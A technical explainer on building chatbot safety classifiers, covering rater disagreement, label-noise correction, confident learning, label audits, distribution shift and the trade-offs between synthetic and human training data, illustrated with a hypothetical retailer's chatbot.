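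Reviewers sometimes disagree even when they read carefully and the rules are clear. Two reviewers may know exactly how risky it is to clean gutters alone on a ladder and still differ on whether a chatbot should help a customer do it. More training would resolve this only by teaching one reviewer to give the other's answer.

*DICES Dataset* (2023) presents a collection of chatbot conversations for studying such differences. It records each rater's verdict and demographic details, and it includes expert ratings of the same conversations. (Movva and colleagues used 350 of these conversations to compare GPT-4 with 112 people.) A more diverse group of raters disagreed much more often, and some demographic characteristics affected their verdicts more than others. *DICES Dataset* argues that this challenges the usual practice of treating a single "gold" label as correct and judging raters by their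 agreement with it.

A majority vote hides these patterns. Suppose the retailer's chatbot jokes that an older customer should leave the drilling to someone younger, and 100 people rate the response. Of the 30 raters over 65, 80% call it harmful, compared with 20% of the other 70. That makes 38 votes for "harmful", so the majority label is "safe", even though most raters in the age group it jokes about disagree. If a panel of five raters were chosen at random, the majority label would be "harmful" about 28% of the time and "safe" otherwise.

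One argument for keeping every vote is that a team can calculate a majority later but can't recover the votes from it. The votes also show which cases are contested, and a classifier can learn from them to predict the share of people who would object. The team can then change how many objections are too many without collecting new labels. Later users need to know who cast the votes to interpret them. *A Standardized Machine-readable Dataset Documentation Format for Responsible AI* (2024) uses the DICES dataset to show how a dataset's description can record its annotators' gender, race and age group.

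A single settled label is easiest to justify when the facts or the policy decide the answer. If 40% of reviewers do not know that two cleaning products react, their votes on advice to mix them are mistakes, and a classifier trained on vote shares would learn to underestimate the danger. Vote shares are also crude when only two or three people label each response. If the retailer wants to report how many responses broke its policy, someone has to decide whether each one did.

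The retailer can store both, along with the reviewers' reasons and the version of the rules they used. It should train the classifier on the specialist's decision for the drain cleaner. For the joke, it could train on the share of votes and let the managers responsible for the policy choose the threshold after seeing how the older raters voted.

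## How label errors change the classifier

Some of the retailer's labels will differ from its written policy, however carefully it collects them. Published error rates for the methods described so far range from about 0.5% to about 50%, but the damage depends on which labels are wrong as well as how many. A classifier trained on labels that miss 30% of the unsafe responses can still learn to rank responses correctly, but it can also learn to pass an entire category of dangerous advice.

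### Three kinds of label noise

| Kind of noise | What the chance of an error depends on | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform | Nothing | A reviewer clicks the wrong button on 3% of all responses |
| Class-dependent | Whether the response is truly safe or unsafe | Reviewers overlook 30% of unsafe responses and wrongly flag 2% of safe ones |
| Content-dependent | What the response says | A judge model passes all advice to mix two particular products, because it has not learned that they react |

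Theorists have studied uniform noise since the 1980s. *Learning with Noisy Labels* (Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues, 2013) gave general guarantees for class-dependent noise, which has two parameters: a, the chance that an unsafe response gets the label "safe", and b, the chance that a safe response gets the label "unsafe".

Let p be the true probability that a response is unsafe, meaning the share of unsafe responses among all those that look the same to the classifier. A response can get the label "unsafe" in two ways. Either it is unsafe and the label is right, which has probability (1 − a) × p, or it is safe and the label is wrong, which has probability b × (1 − p). With enough data, the classifier learns the sum:

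learned probability = (1 − a) × p + b × (1 − p) = (1 − a − b) × p + b

This is a straight line in p, and it slopes upwards as long as a + b is less than 1. If a + b equals 1, every response gets the same learned probability and the labels contain no information.

### Where to put the threshold

Suppose a is 0.30 and b is 0.02. The learned probability is then 0.68 × p + 0.02.

| True probability | Learned probability |
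|---|---|
| 0 | 0.02 |
| 0.01 | 0.027 |
| 0.10 | 0.088 |
| 0.50 | 0.36 |
| 0.71 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.70 |

If the retailer flags responses with a learned probability above 0.5, it flags only those whose true probability of being unsafe exceeds about 0.71. To flag every response that is more likely unsafe than safe, it should set the threshold at (1 − a + b) / 2, which is 0.36 here. Under uniform noise, a equals b and the correct threshold stays at 0.5.

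The retailer may prefer to flag anything with at least a 10% chance of being unsafe, since a missed danger does more harm than a false alarm. *Cost-Sensitive Learning with Noisy Labels* (Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues, 2018) proves that the same line gives the correct threshold for any such target. For the 10% target, the threshold is 0.088.

Class-dependent noise does not change the order of the responses, because a higher true probability always means a higher learned one. Menon, van Rooyen and colleagues (2015) prove in *Learning from Corrupted Binary Labels via Class-Probability Estimation* that the classifier with the best AUROC on the noisy labels also has the best AUROC on the correct ones. The only difficulty with class-dependent noise is therefore finding the threshold, as *Noisy Labels for Weakly Supervised Gamma Hadron Classification* (2021) notes.

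That result assumes plenty of data, and a low base rate greatly increases how much the retailer needs. If the retailer labelled its whole log with these error rates, 97.9% of the labels would be correct. But 1,400 unsafe responses and 19,960 safe ones would be labelled "unsafe", so only about 7% of the "unsafe" labels would be correct. Most of the problem comes from b. Halving b would raise the 7% to 12%, while halving a would raise it only to 8%.

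Menon and colleagues bound how far a learned classifier can fall short of the best possible one. Label noise multiplies this bound by 1 / (1 − α − β), where α is the share of "unsafe" labels that are wrong and β is the share of "safe" labels that are wrong. With error rates of a = 0.30 and b = 0.02, this factor is about 1.4 for a training set that is half unsafe and about 15 for the retailer's log.

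Rebalancing the data after labelling moves the threshold again. Suppose the retailer keeps all 21,360 responses labelled "unsafe" and adds an equal number labelled "safe". A response that is certainly safe then gets a learned probability of about 48%, and a threshold of 0.5 flags every response whose true probability is above the base rate of 0.2%. Menon and colleagues prove that a threshold at the base rate minimises balanced error, the average of the miss rate and the false-alarm rate, whatever a and b are. But balanced error gives 20 missed unsafe responses the same weight as 9,980 false alarms, and the retailer may want to weight them differently.

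### Why more data does not fix systematic errors

Now suppose that 600 of the 2,000 unsafe responses advise mixing the two products in the table above. The judge labels all 600 "safe" and the other 1,400 "unsafe". The value of a is still 0.30, but the errors now depend on what the response says.

If the errors were random, about 70% of the examples of each unsafe kind would be labelled correctly. With 100 examples of one kind, that share would typically vary by about 5 percentage points from sample to sample, and with 10,000 examples by about 0.5 points. More data would bring the learned probability closer to 0.70, well above the 0.36 cutoff.

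Because of the judge's errors, the classifier's learned probability that advice to mix the products is unsafe approaches zero. The classifier learns from 100 examples that this advice is safe, and 10,000 examples reinforce the error. The retailer could measure *a* correctly, move its threshold to 0.36 and still miss all 600 cases.

Errors that depend on content are not always this harmful. If a kind of response is clearly unsafe under the policy and more than half of its labels are right, a classifier trained on enough data will give it a probability of being unsafe above 0.5. The classifier can therefore still learn the right rule when 40% of the labels for borderline responses are wrong, but not when 60% are. Theory also supports some tolerance of such errors. Natarajan and colleagues cite a 1998 result by Tom Bylander, who extended a guarantee for learning linear classifiers to label noise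 that varies with an example's distance from the boundary.

The source of the labels affects which kind of error is likely:

- Human reviewers make random slips, but they also share gaps in knowledge and misread unclear rules in similar ways. When many people divide the work, one person's private misunderstanding affects only part of the data and acts more like random noise.
- A judge model applies the same misconception to every response it labels. Its errors are therefore mostly systematic, like the false flags on comments containing "you".
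- A generator that refuses to write unsafe text produces class-dependent errors, since it seldom refuses to write safe text. These also depend on content if it refuses most often on the gravest topics. A generator that misunderstands a rule will mislabel most of what it writes under that rule.

Labelling random responses from the log "safe" without reading them adds little noise. If the unsafe examples are typical of the unsafe responses in the log, the few wrong labels barely change the factor in Menon and colleagues' bound.

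### Correcting for known error rates

To move the threshold, the retailer needs estimates of a and b. It can get them by running the judge on the 100 unsafe and 200 safe responses whose labels humans have already reviewed. If the judge passes 30 of the unsafe responses and flags 4 of the safe ones, the estimates are 30% for a (95% confidence interval about 22% to 40%) and 2% for b (about 1% to 5%).

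These intervals put the cut for a true probability of 0.5 somewhere between 0.31 and 0.42, which is precise enough to be useful. But a low cut is much more sensitive to b. If the retailer wants to flag everything with a true probability above 1%, it will choose a cut of 0.027. If b is really 5%, even a certainly safe response has a learned probability of 0.05, so the classifier will flag the whole log.

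Menon and colleagues show that a team can also estimate the noise from the learned probabilities alone, provided that some responses are certainly safe, others are certainly unsafe, and the probabilities are accurate at both extremes. In the retailer's example, the probabilities run from b to 1 − a, or 0.02 to 0.70, so b is 0.02 and a is 0.30. The method fails if the errors depend on content.

Instead of moving the threshold afterwards, the retailer can change the loss, the penalty that training tries to minimise. Natarajan and colleagues' corrected loss combines the penalty for each possible true label:

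- For a response labelled "unsafe": [(1 − b) × loss if unsafe − a × loss if safe] / (1 − a − b)
- For a response labelled "safe": [(1 − a) × loss if safe − b × loss if unsafe] / (1 − a − b)

With the retailer's error rates, the corrected loss for a response labelled "unsafe" is 1.44 times the usual loss for "unsafe" minus 0.44 times the loss for "safe". The corrected loss, averaged over the labels a response might have received, equals the usual loss on its true label. The subtraction is a problem in practice because a large network can memorise a response labelled "unsafe" and drive its loss far below zero by becoming certain that the response is unsafe. A simpler version only changes the weights, to 0.64 for errors on responses labelled "unsafe" and 0.36 for errors on those labelled "safe".

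In the 2018 experiments, Natarajan and colleagues randomly flipped labels in seven standard datasets, at three noise settings each. The corrected loss had higher overall accuracy than ordinary logistic regression in 16 of the 21 comparisons. In one dataset of spam emails, it raised accuracy from 72% to 89%. But its average accuracy across the two classes was lower in 16 of the 21. This fits the proof that balanced error needs no correction, and it suggests that some of the gain in overall accuracy came from favouring the larger class. For a retailer whose unsafe class is tiny, ordinary training with a corrected threshold is the better starting point.

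They also tested what happens when a team misjudges the noise rates, and accuracy usually changed little. But the six datasets in that test had at least 29% of their examples in the smaller class, so the result is weak evidence about what would happen at a base rate of 0.2%.

### Finding suspect labels with confident learning

A different approach is to find the wrong labels and remove or correct them. Confident learning, which Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang (2019), in *Confident Learning*, developed from several earlier methods, uses a model's own predictions for this:

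1. Split the data into four parts. Train a model on three, predict the labels of the fourth, and repeat until every example has a prediction from a model that did not train on it.
2. Set a threshold for each class, equal to the average probability that the model gives that class among the examples labelled with it.
3. Treat a label as suspect if the example reaches the threshold for the other class. If it reaches both thresholds, use the class with the higher probability.
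4. Count the suspect labels in each direction to estimate the error rates, remove those examples, and train again with weights that make up for the removals.

Suppose a model gives the responses labelled "unsafe" an average unsafe probability of 0.55. A response labelled "safe" with an unsafe probability of 0.70 would be suspect because it exceeds that average. Setting a separate threshold for each class in this way helps when the model is overconfident about one class or when one class is rare.

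Northcutt and colleagues prove that the method finds every label error and flags no correct labels under three conditions. The noise must be class-dependent. Each label must be more common in its own class than in any other, which for two classes means that a + b is below 1. The model's errors must be small enough to leave every prediction on the correct side of the thresholds.

Under these conditions, the method would work even on the retailer's log, where 93% of the "unsafe" labels are wrong, but the margin would be tiny. A truly safe response would ideally have a safe probability of 0.9800, and the threshold would be 0.9796, so a prediction of 0.979 would leave a false "unsafe" label in place.

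Natural errors may not meet the conditions. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) found that the errors that confident learning flagged did not match those that people recognised.

*Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (Larson and Leach, 2026) audits RVL-CDIP, a set of 400,000 scanned pages in 16 categories such as letters, memos and invoices. Seven undergraduates checked every label over about two years, using written criteria that the original dataset lacked. The project lead reviewed every label they rejected or were unsure about, and a sample of those they accepted. About 10.5% of the labels were wrong, including 31% of those in the "letter" category. Of the pages wrongly labelled as letters that the team could assign to another category, 84% were memos.

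Larson and Leach then applied confident learning to the test pages, using eleven models trained on the original labels. The review had found 11.8% of the test pages' labels wrong or doubtful. Confident learning estimated that 2.0% to 6.0% were wrong, depending on the model, and flagged 10.5% to 22.8% of the labels that the review had questioned. The most accurate model found the fewest of these. Flagging every page where the model disagreed with the label found more of them, between 23.5% and 38.4%.

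They explain that the errors are frequent and mostly of the same kind, so a model trained on them learns the wrong convention. If enough memos in the training data are labelled "letter", the model will confidently call similar memos letters, and its predictions will agree with the wrong labels. The retailer would have the same problem with its 600 responses about mixing products. Because the judge labelled all of them "safe", the model would learn to do the same, and confident learning would flag none of them.

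The method was still useful for deciding which pages to read first. Between 40% and 57% of the flagged pages had a wrong or doubtful label, three to five times the share among all test pages. But a short list of flagged pages is not evidence that the remaining labels are right.

### Labelling again and auditing

Repeated labelling works well against independent errors. Suppose three reviewers independently label each response, and each mislabels 30% of unsafe responses (a) and 2% of safe ones (b). Taking the majority label lowers a to 22% and b to 0.12%. If 0.2% of responses are unsafe, the share of "unsafe" labels that are correct rises from 7% to 57%.

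Labelling the whole log three times would take about 50,000 hours at a minute per response. Most of the benefit comes from removing false "unsafe" labels, so the retailer could have two more reviewers read only the 21,360 responses already labelled "unsafe". This would take about 710 hours, and 62% of the remaining "unsafe" labels would be correct. It would not correct the 600 unsafe responses labelled "safe", and it would wrongly remove the "unsafe" label from another 126. Extra labels help much less if the labellers share the same misconceptions, as judge models often do.

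To decide whether any of this is worthwhile, the retailer needs to know how many labels are wrong, and a sample can be enough to estimate that. Larson's earlier study of RVL-CDIP checked 16,000 training labels and estimated an error rate of 8.1%. The full review of the training data found 9.0% using the same definition. The full review was better at revealing patterns, such as press releases split between two categories.

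An auditor would often like to stop as soon as the estimate is precise enough. Standard confidence intervals do not allow this, because they assume that the auditor fixed the number of checks in advance. Lin, Krever and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Mislabels Are Equal*, describe a method called ATLAS whose interval stays valid whenever the auditor stops. It works as follows:

1. Divide the records into groups by their current label and, if useful, by their source.
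2. Predict each group's error rate from the checks so far.
3. Choose a group at random, favouring large groups with uncertain labels, and have an expert check one record from it.
4. Update the estimate, weighting the result to offset the higher chance of choosing some groups.
5. Stop when the interval is narrow enough.

If the predictions in step 2 are poor, the audit takes longer but the interval is still valid. On 33,403 species labels from wildlife monitoring in Kenya, ATLAS needed a median of 603 expert checks to estimate the error rate to within 2 percentage points. An earlier method with the same kind of guarantee needed 4,021. Most of the saving came from how ATLAS builds its interval, since it needed only 814 checks even when it chose records at random. On three other datasets, choosing records selectively saved between 4% and 19% of checks. Lin and colleagues expect selective choice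 to help little when uncertainty is similar across groups.

Their method can also give some errors more weight than others. For example, conservation payments may depend on a diversity score, and labelling cattle as lions inflates it. In the Kenyan data, the score was 8.16 with the original labels and 4.94 with the experts' labels.

For the retailer, the weights would change which labels to check. In the sample of 20,000 responses described earlier, the judge flagged 346, of which 198 were safe, and missed 16 unsafe ones. If both kinds of error count equally, the method's formula assigns about 23% of the checks to flagged responses, excluding the checks it spreads evenly for exploration. If missing an unsafe response counts ten times as much as flagging a safe one, that share falls to about 3%, and nearly all the other checks go towards finding unsafe responses among those labelled "safe".

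ATLAS treats the expert's label as the truth, so it cannot detect a misconception that the expert shares with the judge. The retailer would also need a different target from the Kenyan study's, because an estimate to within 2 points would tell it very little when only about 1% of its 20,000 labels are wrong. It would learn more by auditing the flagged and unflagged responses separately, to find what share of the flagged ones are safe and how many unsafe ones the judge missed.

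## When training data differ from real conversations

A classifier trained on correct labels can still do badly on the retailer's log if its training data differ from real conversations. Researchers call this difference distribution shift. It takes three forms, which often occur together.

| What changes | Example | Can the retailer repair it without new labels? |
|---|---|---|
| The texts | The training responses are tidy and in English, but some real conversations are long, messy or in Spanish | Sometimes, by generating training text that resembles unlabelled real text |
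| The base rate | Half of the training responses are unsafe, compared with 0.2% of the log | Yes, if it knows the real rate and the texts within each class look the same |
| The meaning of "unsafe" | The retailer decides that the chatbot should no longer explain how to wire a socket | Only if the existing labels already record the distinction |

### Adjusting for the base rate

Suppose the retailer trains a classifier on its 2,000 generated responses, half of them unsafe, and the classifier gives a logged response a 0.9 probability of being unsafe. That figure is far too high for the log. By Bayes' rule, the odds that a response is unsafe have two factors:

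odds = (frequency of such text among unsafe responses / its frequency among safe ones) × base-rate odds

The classifier learned the first factor from the texts and the second from the make-up of its training set. The retailer can keep the first and replace the second:

real odds = classifier's odds × (real base-rate odds / training base-rate odds)

A probability of 0.9 means odds of 0.9 / 0.1, or 9. The training odds are 0.5 / 0.5, or 1, and the real odds are 0.002 / 0.998, or about 0.002. The adjusted odds are therefore 9 × 0.002 / 1, or 0.018, which is a probability of about 1.8%.

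| Classifier's probability | Adjusted, at a 0.2% base rate | Adjusted, at a 1% base rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.2% | 1% |
| 0.9 | 1.8% | 8% |
| 0.99 | 17% | 50% |
| 0.999 | 67% | 91% |

The adjustment leaves the order of the responses unchanged, so the retailer could get the same result by moving its threshold instead. To flag every response with at least a 10% chance of being unsafe, it would set the threshold at 0.982. But the right threshold depends on a base rate that the retailer does not know, and real rates can be very low. In the AI Security Institute's trial of personal advice, reviewers confirmed potentially harmful advice in 0.09% of messages.

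The formula also assumes that the safe and unsafe responses in the training set each resemble those in the log. The retailer's generated data don't meet this assumption. All the generated safe responses deal with hazards, because each is the counterpart of a dangerous one, while most safe responses in the log are about things like deliveries and returns. Of the 100,000 logged responses that mention chemicals, electricity or ladders, 1,600 are unsafe, so the base rate in that group is 1.6%. For a response about drain cleaner, the retailer should use that rate, which corrects a score of 0.9 to 13% instead of 1.8%. When the texts within a class differ in less obvious ways, no choice of base rate will fix the probabilities. With the simulated scores, for example, the corrected estimate was still 23%, while the true figure was about 1%.

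A classifier trained on roughly balanced data can still perform well on real traffic. Wróbel, Kowalski and colleagues (2026), in *Bielik Guard*, trained Polish safety classifiers on a set that they deliberately made about 45% harmful. On real user prompts, 78% of the smaller model's flags were correct, compared with 32% for HerBERT-PL-Guard, a rival of the same size. They attribute part of that precision to a corrected threshold for crime; before the correction, precision was 67%. The stricter threshold also reduced recall on a separate set of harmful prompts from 70% to 56%.

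The ranking of the two classifiers reversed on another test. Górski, Jakalak and Jakubowski (2026), in *Baszta*, ran both on PolyGuard-PL, a set of prompts translated into Polish, 43.7% of them harmful. HerBERT-PL-Guard had an F1 of 0.82 and Bielik Guard 0.48. Górski and colleagues point to the difference in base rates, but that can't be the whole explanation, because the ranking by false-positive rate also reversed. HerBERT-PL-Guard had the lower rate on PolyGuard-PL (7% against 20%) but the higher rate on real prompts (4.7% against 0.6%). The texts, the definitions of harm and Bielik Guard's thresholds also differed between the two tests.

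### When the texts change

When chatbots became popular, moderation tools had to classify an unfamiliar kind of text. For *ToxicChat*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2023) collected prompts that people sent to the Vicuna chatbot over two weeks in spring 2023 and labelled about 7% of them toxic. OpenAI's moderation service at the time caught 11.7% of the toxic prompts, and Perspective API caught 2.7%. Most of the prompts they flagged were toxic, so their main failure was missing toxic prompts. People on social media tend to state their views directly, while chatbot users ask questions and give instructions, which can sound friendly even when the request is toxic.

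Lin, Wang and colleagues then trained the same small model separately on each of six older toxicity datasets and on half of their own data. Tested on the other half, the model scored an F1 of 0.72 when trained on their own data and 0.52 when trained on the best of the older datasets. Training on all six older datasets together gave only 0.43, so adding more of the older data did not help. Their own data may have done better partly because the same team labelled both halves.

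A new version of the chatbot can cause a similar problem. Suppose the old version declined dangerous requests with a short apology, while the new one explains that the two products would release a poisonous gas. A classifier that learned to associate apologies with safety and poisonous gas with danger may flag the new refusals. Judge models are sensitive to such changes. In *Know Thy Judge* (Eiras, Zemour and colleagues, 2025), the share of harmful responses that a safety judge missed rose by up to 24 percentage points on the same dataset when the style of the responses changed. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) cites a finding that an apologetic opening alone shifted judges' preferences by up to 98%, and warns that a judge validated on one model's responses can do worse on another's.

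The retailer can test for this without labelling anything. *Safer or Luckier?* (2025) describes a test that asks a judge which of two almost identical responses is safer, when one has an added phrase irrelevant to safety and the right answer is a tie. For a classifier that scores one response at a time, the retailer could add an apology to 500 responses and see how much the scores change. If they change a lot, the retailer could have a language model rewrite labelled responses in the new chatbot's style and add them to the training data. The old labels still apply as long as the rewriting keeps the meaning.

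### From templates to outside conversations

In *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems*, Mishra, Chukkapalli and Naik (2026) examined a larger difference between training and test text. They studied conversations that gradually become unsafe through messages that each look harmless. They trained classifiers on conversations of eight user messages built from templates, then tested the classifiers on 750 harmful and 222 benign conversations from other sources, each with three user messages.

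| Method | AUROC on the outside conversations |
|---|---|
| Weighted sum of three warning signals | 0.063 |
| Small neural network that pools the signals across messages | 0.491 |
| CRA-Net, which follows the signals from one message to the next | 0.919 |
| CRA-Net, also trained to ignore the type of attack | 0.929 |

The small network was no better than chance, although it had reached about 0.80 on one version of the templated conversations. The weighted sum was much worse than chance, ranking a benign conversation above a harmful one about 94% of the time. One of its signals measures how far a conversation moves from its opening topic, and ordinary users often change the subject. In a similar test, Mishra and colleagues found that this signal responded more to topic variety than to harm.

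CRA-Net ranked the outside conversations well, but a threshold set to catch 90% of the harmful templated conversations caught only 20.7% of the harmful outside ones. AUROC alone would not have revealed this problem, because it measures ranking rather than performance at a particular threshold.

The harmful conversations are mostly machine-written, although Mishra and colleagues call them human-authored. They come from *CoSafe* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2024), which used GPT-4 to expand single harmful prompts into dialogues. People edited only the prompts that triggered GPT-4's safety mechanisms. The benign conversations come from ShareGPT, a collection of chats that ChatGPT users chose to share. CRA-Net's 0.919 may therefore partly reflect differences between GPT-4's writing and that of real users. The experiment shows that a classifier's ranking can collapse when the source of the text changes,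 but it doesn't test performance on real attacks.

Even the templated results depended on wording. When the team added eight paraphrases of each template, then retrained and retested CRA-Net, its AUROC fell from 0.993 to 0.829, so repeated phrases had made the original task easier. CRA-Net could do even worse on new kinds of harm. The team trained it on two types of attack and tested it on a third. AUROC was 1.00 when the third type wore down the chatbot's refusals, but 0.00 when it pieced together private information about someone. The benign conversations in the private-information test discussed historical figures such as Marie Curie, and CRA-Net treated the many names in them as sensitive information.

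Existing safety models reacted differently. Llama Guard 3 had an AUROC of 0.996 on templated conversations and 0.695 on the outside ones, while Qwen3Guard scored above 0.99 on both. The retailer therefore can't assume that performance will fall by a fixed amount between synthetic and real text. Prem's *MiniGuard-v0.1*, a company's account of its own small safety model, reports a smaller gap. The model reached 99.5% of a larger model's accuracy on benchmarks and 91.1% of its F1 on production traffic, although the switch from accuracy to F1 could explain part of that gap.

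### A classifier that scored higher on "real" text

Classifiers do not always score lower on real data than on synthetic data. In *Libra*, Chen, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained Libra-Tiny, a small Chinese-language safety classifier, on about 240,000 synthetic examples and 18,000 that they call real. It was 79.7% accurate on "real" test items and 74.2% on synthetic ones. The team had kept only test items on which two language models disagreed, so both sets were harder than usual.

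The mix of safe and unsafe items could explain this result. Unsafe items make up 70% of the "real" group and 60% of the synthetic one, so a program that called everything unsafe would score ten points higher on the "real" group, where Libra-Tiny's lead was under six points.

People may not have written all of the "real" questions. Chen and colleagues took them from Safety-Prompts. Sun, Zhang and colleagues expanded that collection to 100,000 prompts by having GPT-3.5-turbo generate more from examples that crowd workers had written (*Safety Assessment of Chinese Large Language Models*, 2023). Language models wrote the responses in both groups. Libra-Tiny shows that synthetic tests aren't always easier, but it provides little evidence of how a classifier trained on synthetic data would do with real users.

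The same doubt applies to a more striking result from Chen and colleagues. When they trained a much larger model on only the synthetic data or only the "real" data, it was about 85% accurate on the "real" test items either way.

### Matching the style of the target

*Baszta*, a report on the Polish safety classifier of the same name, describes one way to fix a mismatch between training and test texts. Górski and colleagues wanted the classifier to work on Gadzi Język, a set of 520 harmful prompts that are mostly orders to a chatbot, such as "Write how...". Most of the training texts were statements, so the team had a GPT-5 model write harmful prompts as orders. The provider's filter blocked about 90% of the requests for self-harm prompts, so the team made those by combining phrases from templates.

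Synthetic prompts made up only 4.9% of the final 26,248 training texts, but when the team removed them all and retrained one version of the model, its average F1 across five categories of harm fell from 0.63 to 0.47. Another version's F1 of 0.985 on crime is weaker evidence, because 505 of the 520 test prompts involve crime and a program that flagged every prompt would score the same. The 16-point drop is also uncertain, because the team chose thresholds using the test prompts and one of the five categories had only four examples.

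The retailer could copy the method by showing its generator a few dozen unlabelled real conversations, so that the generator imitates real customers' spelling and habits.

Matching the style may not fix the probabilities, however. An earlier version of Baszta gave self-harm prompts an average probability of 0.81 on familiar text but 0.27 on Gadzi Język, where a threshold of 0.5 would miss many of them. Its AUROC for self-harm on that dataset was still 0.94, but the dataset has no safe prompts, so the figure measures only how well the model separated self-harm from other harmful requests.

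When the team corrected the probabilities with labelled examples from familiar text, average F1 rose only from 0.18 to 0.22. Choosing thresholds on Gadzi Język itself gave 0.60. Fitting the final model's probabilities and thresholds to Gadzi Język gave an F1 of about 0.70, but the model then flagged every safe text as crime. After the team refitted it on data that included safe text, it flagged 5.5% of safe texts, and its F1 on Gadzi Język fell to 0.50. A team that recalibrates a classifier therefore needs labelled examples of both safe and unsafe text, and they should come from the conversations where it will use the classifier.

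### When "unsafe" changes its meaning

At the settings that flagged 5.5% of safe texts, Baszta flagged 85.5% of the posts labelled harmless in BAN-PL, a collection from the Polish social network Wykop.pl. BAN-PL's labels are based on whether moderators removed a post, and the posts they left up contain plenty of swearing and insults. Baszta had learned to flag such language wherever it appears, so many of those flags were right by its own definition but wrong by BAN-PL's. Bielik Guard flagged only 23% of the same posts and had a better F1, so it was possible to learn BAN-PL's definition.

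Suppose the retailer bans instructions for wiring a socket. The conversations and the classifier's scores stay the same, but some responses labelled "safe" are now unsafe. How much work this takes depends on where the labels came from:

- Reviewers can relabel only the responses about electrical work.
- A judge model can label those responses again under the revised policy.
- A generator can write new examples from the revised policy. With the debate method of Mazza and Levi, this mostly costs computing time.

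Some changes need no new labels. For example, if the retailer decides to count property damage as unsafe, it can lower the cutoff from severity 2 to 1, provided its reviewers recorded severity.

Human labels can go out of date even when the policy stays the same. Advice to use a particular ladder may have been correctly labelled "safe" last year, but that label is wrong if the manufacturer has since recalled the ladder because its steps break. Social norms also change, and Wróbel and colleagues keep their public labelling site open partly so that they can recalibrate Bielik Guard when they do. Old labels can stay in use for a long time. For example, the testing company Artificial Analysis uses ToxicChat, whose prompts date from spring 2023, as one of three datasets in a current benchmark of safety models. The retailer should store the date with each label and have reviewers recheck a sample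 when the products or the rules change.

### Detecting a shift

Training a second classifier to tell synthetic responses from real ones can help find differences in the texts. The retailer could use 1,000 generated safe responses and 1,000 random responses from the log, holding back some of each for testing. If the classifier's AUROC on the held-back responses is well above 0.5, the retailer could look for the features that distinguish the generated text, such as a missing order number or the same cheerful closing line, and change its instructions to the generator.

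Lakara, Shi and Silavong (2026), in *Fence*, automated the revision of prompts for generating synthetic data at JPMorgan Chase, using three prompted language models. The first generates text, the second is given one real and one synthetic example and explains which is which, and the third uses those explanations to rewrite the first model's prompt. The team tested classifiers trained on the generated text only on real queries with human labels. For detecting prompt injection, F1 averaged over safe and unsafe queries was 0.92, compared with 0.86 when the generator had only one attempt. For detecting off-topic queries, it was 0.66, compared with 0.45. Labelling every query safe in the off-topic test would have scored 0.44.

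All the synthetic examples in that project were unsafe and all the real ones were safe. When Lakara and colleagues let the system rewrite the second model's prompt as well, that model began to judge whether a text was safe instead of whether it was real, so they kept its prompt fixed. The retailer can avoid this problem by comparing generated safe text with real safe text and, separately, generated unsafe responses with the 100 real ones it found through complaints.

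Not every difference affects the risk classifier, so the retailer should also compare the classifier's scores on generated and logged responses. As with the simulated scores, an unexpectedly high share of flags in the log would indicate a problem but not its cause. A sudden change after a chatbot update is also a warning. But the classifier may give low scores to a new kind of dangerous advice, which would then go unnoticed, and a change of policy does not affect the scores.

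Reviewers can answer these questions only by labelling new responses, and a small sample is often enough to reveal a problem. About 31 of every 200 responses flagged by the classifier described at the start should be unsafe, typically give or take 5. If reviewers read 200 new flagged responses and find only 12 unsafe ones, something has probably changed. Unsafe responses that the classifier missed are harder to find, because 200 random unflagged responses would contain 0.04 unsafe ones on average. Reviewers looking for them should start with responses that score just below the threshold, or that mention chemicals, electricity or ladders.

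## Comparing the two kinds of data and dividing a budget

A few hundred human labels can reveal a shift, but the retailer also has to decide how many to buy for training. Several studies, most of them not about safety, compare the same model trained on synthetic data and on human data. Their results seem to conflict, partly because some studies compare equal numbers of examples and others compare equal spending.

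### Equal numbers of examples

*Better as Generators Than Classifiers* (Pecher, Cegin and colleagues, 2026) compared the two kinds of data in 11 languages. The tasks were to identify a text's sentiment, its topic, the intent behind a request and, in English only, sarcasm. Llama 3 70B wrote labelled examples after seeing ten human ones. The team fine-tuned a small multilingual model on either synthetic or human examples, and repeated each run 20 times with different samples and starting conditions.

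With up to about 100 examples, the two kinds of data gave similar accuracy. Beyond that, accuracy kept rising with human data and levelled off with synthetic data. At 400 examples, accuracy with human data was higher by up to 5 percentage points in English and German, and by up to 10 in languages with less text to learn from, such as Welsh and Swahili. Training on human data also produced fewer runs in which the model did worse than guessing.

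*A Little Human Data Goes A Long Way* (Ashok and May, 2024) used larger training sets, kept the number of examples fixed, and gradually replaced human examples with ones from GPT-3.5. The eight datasets involved checking a claim against a text or answering questions about a text. Replacing up to 90% of the human examples usually lowered performance only slightly, but replacing the last 10% lowered it much more. With 5,000 training examples, models that had 125 human examples reliably did better than models that had none. The pattern was the same when GPT-4 or Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the synthetic examples.

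Human training data might have an unfair advantage in such tests, because the same project usually produced the test data, and the two sets could share quirks. Ashok and May checked this for claims by training on some datasets and testing on another. Accuracy still fell as the share of synthetic data rose.

The reason synthetic data falls behind is less clear. Pecher and colleagues blame a lack of variety, and they had not told their generator to vary its examples. But Ashok and May's synthetic examples gave worse results even though they were about as varied as the human ones, and more varied in some datasets. Their generator also copied more wording from the source text, which people tended to rephrase. If that copying is part of the cause, the retailer would need examples in customers' own words as well as more scenarios.

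The text itself usually shows whether a claim is supported in these tasks, but whether a response about a ladder is unsafe depends on the safety policy. The crossover at 100 examples and the figure of 125 are therefore poor guides to how many labels the retailer needs. Because it appeared in very different tasks, the general pattern is more likely to carry over: synthetic examples are most useful when there is little other data, and adding a small number of human examples can help a lot.

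### Cyberbullying, a closer task

Detecting cyberbullying is closer to the retailer's problem, because harm often depends on the conversation. In *Synthetic vs. Gold*, Kazemi, Kalaivendan and colleagues (2025) found that a classifier trained only on synthetic messages performed almost as well as one trained on authentic messages. Replacing half of the authentic messages with synthetic ones gave 79.8% accuracy, compared with 80.9% for authentic messages alone. Adding synthetic messages to the full authentic set raised accuracy to as much as 82.2%, a gain of 1.3 points, but this also increased the amount of training data.

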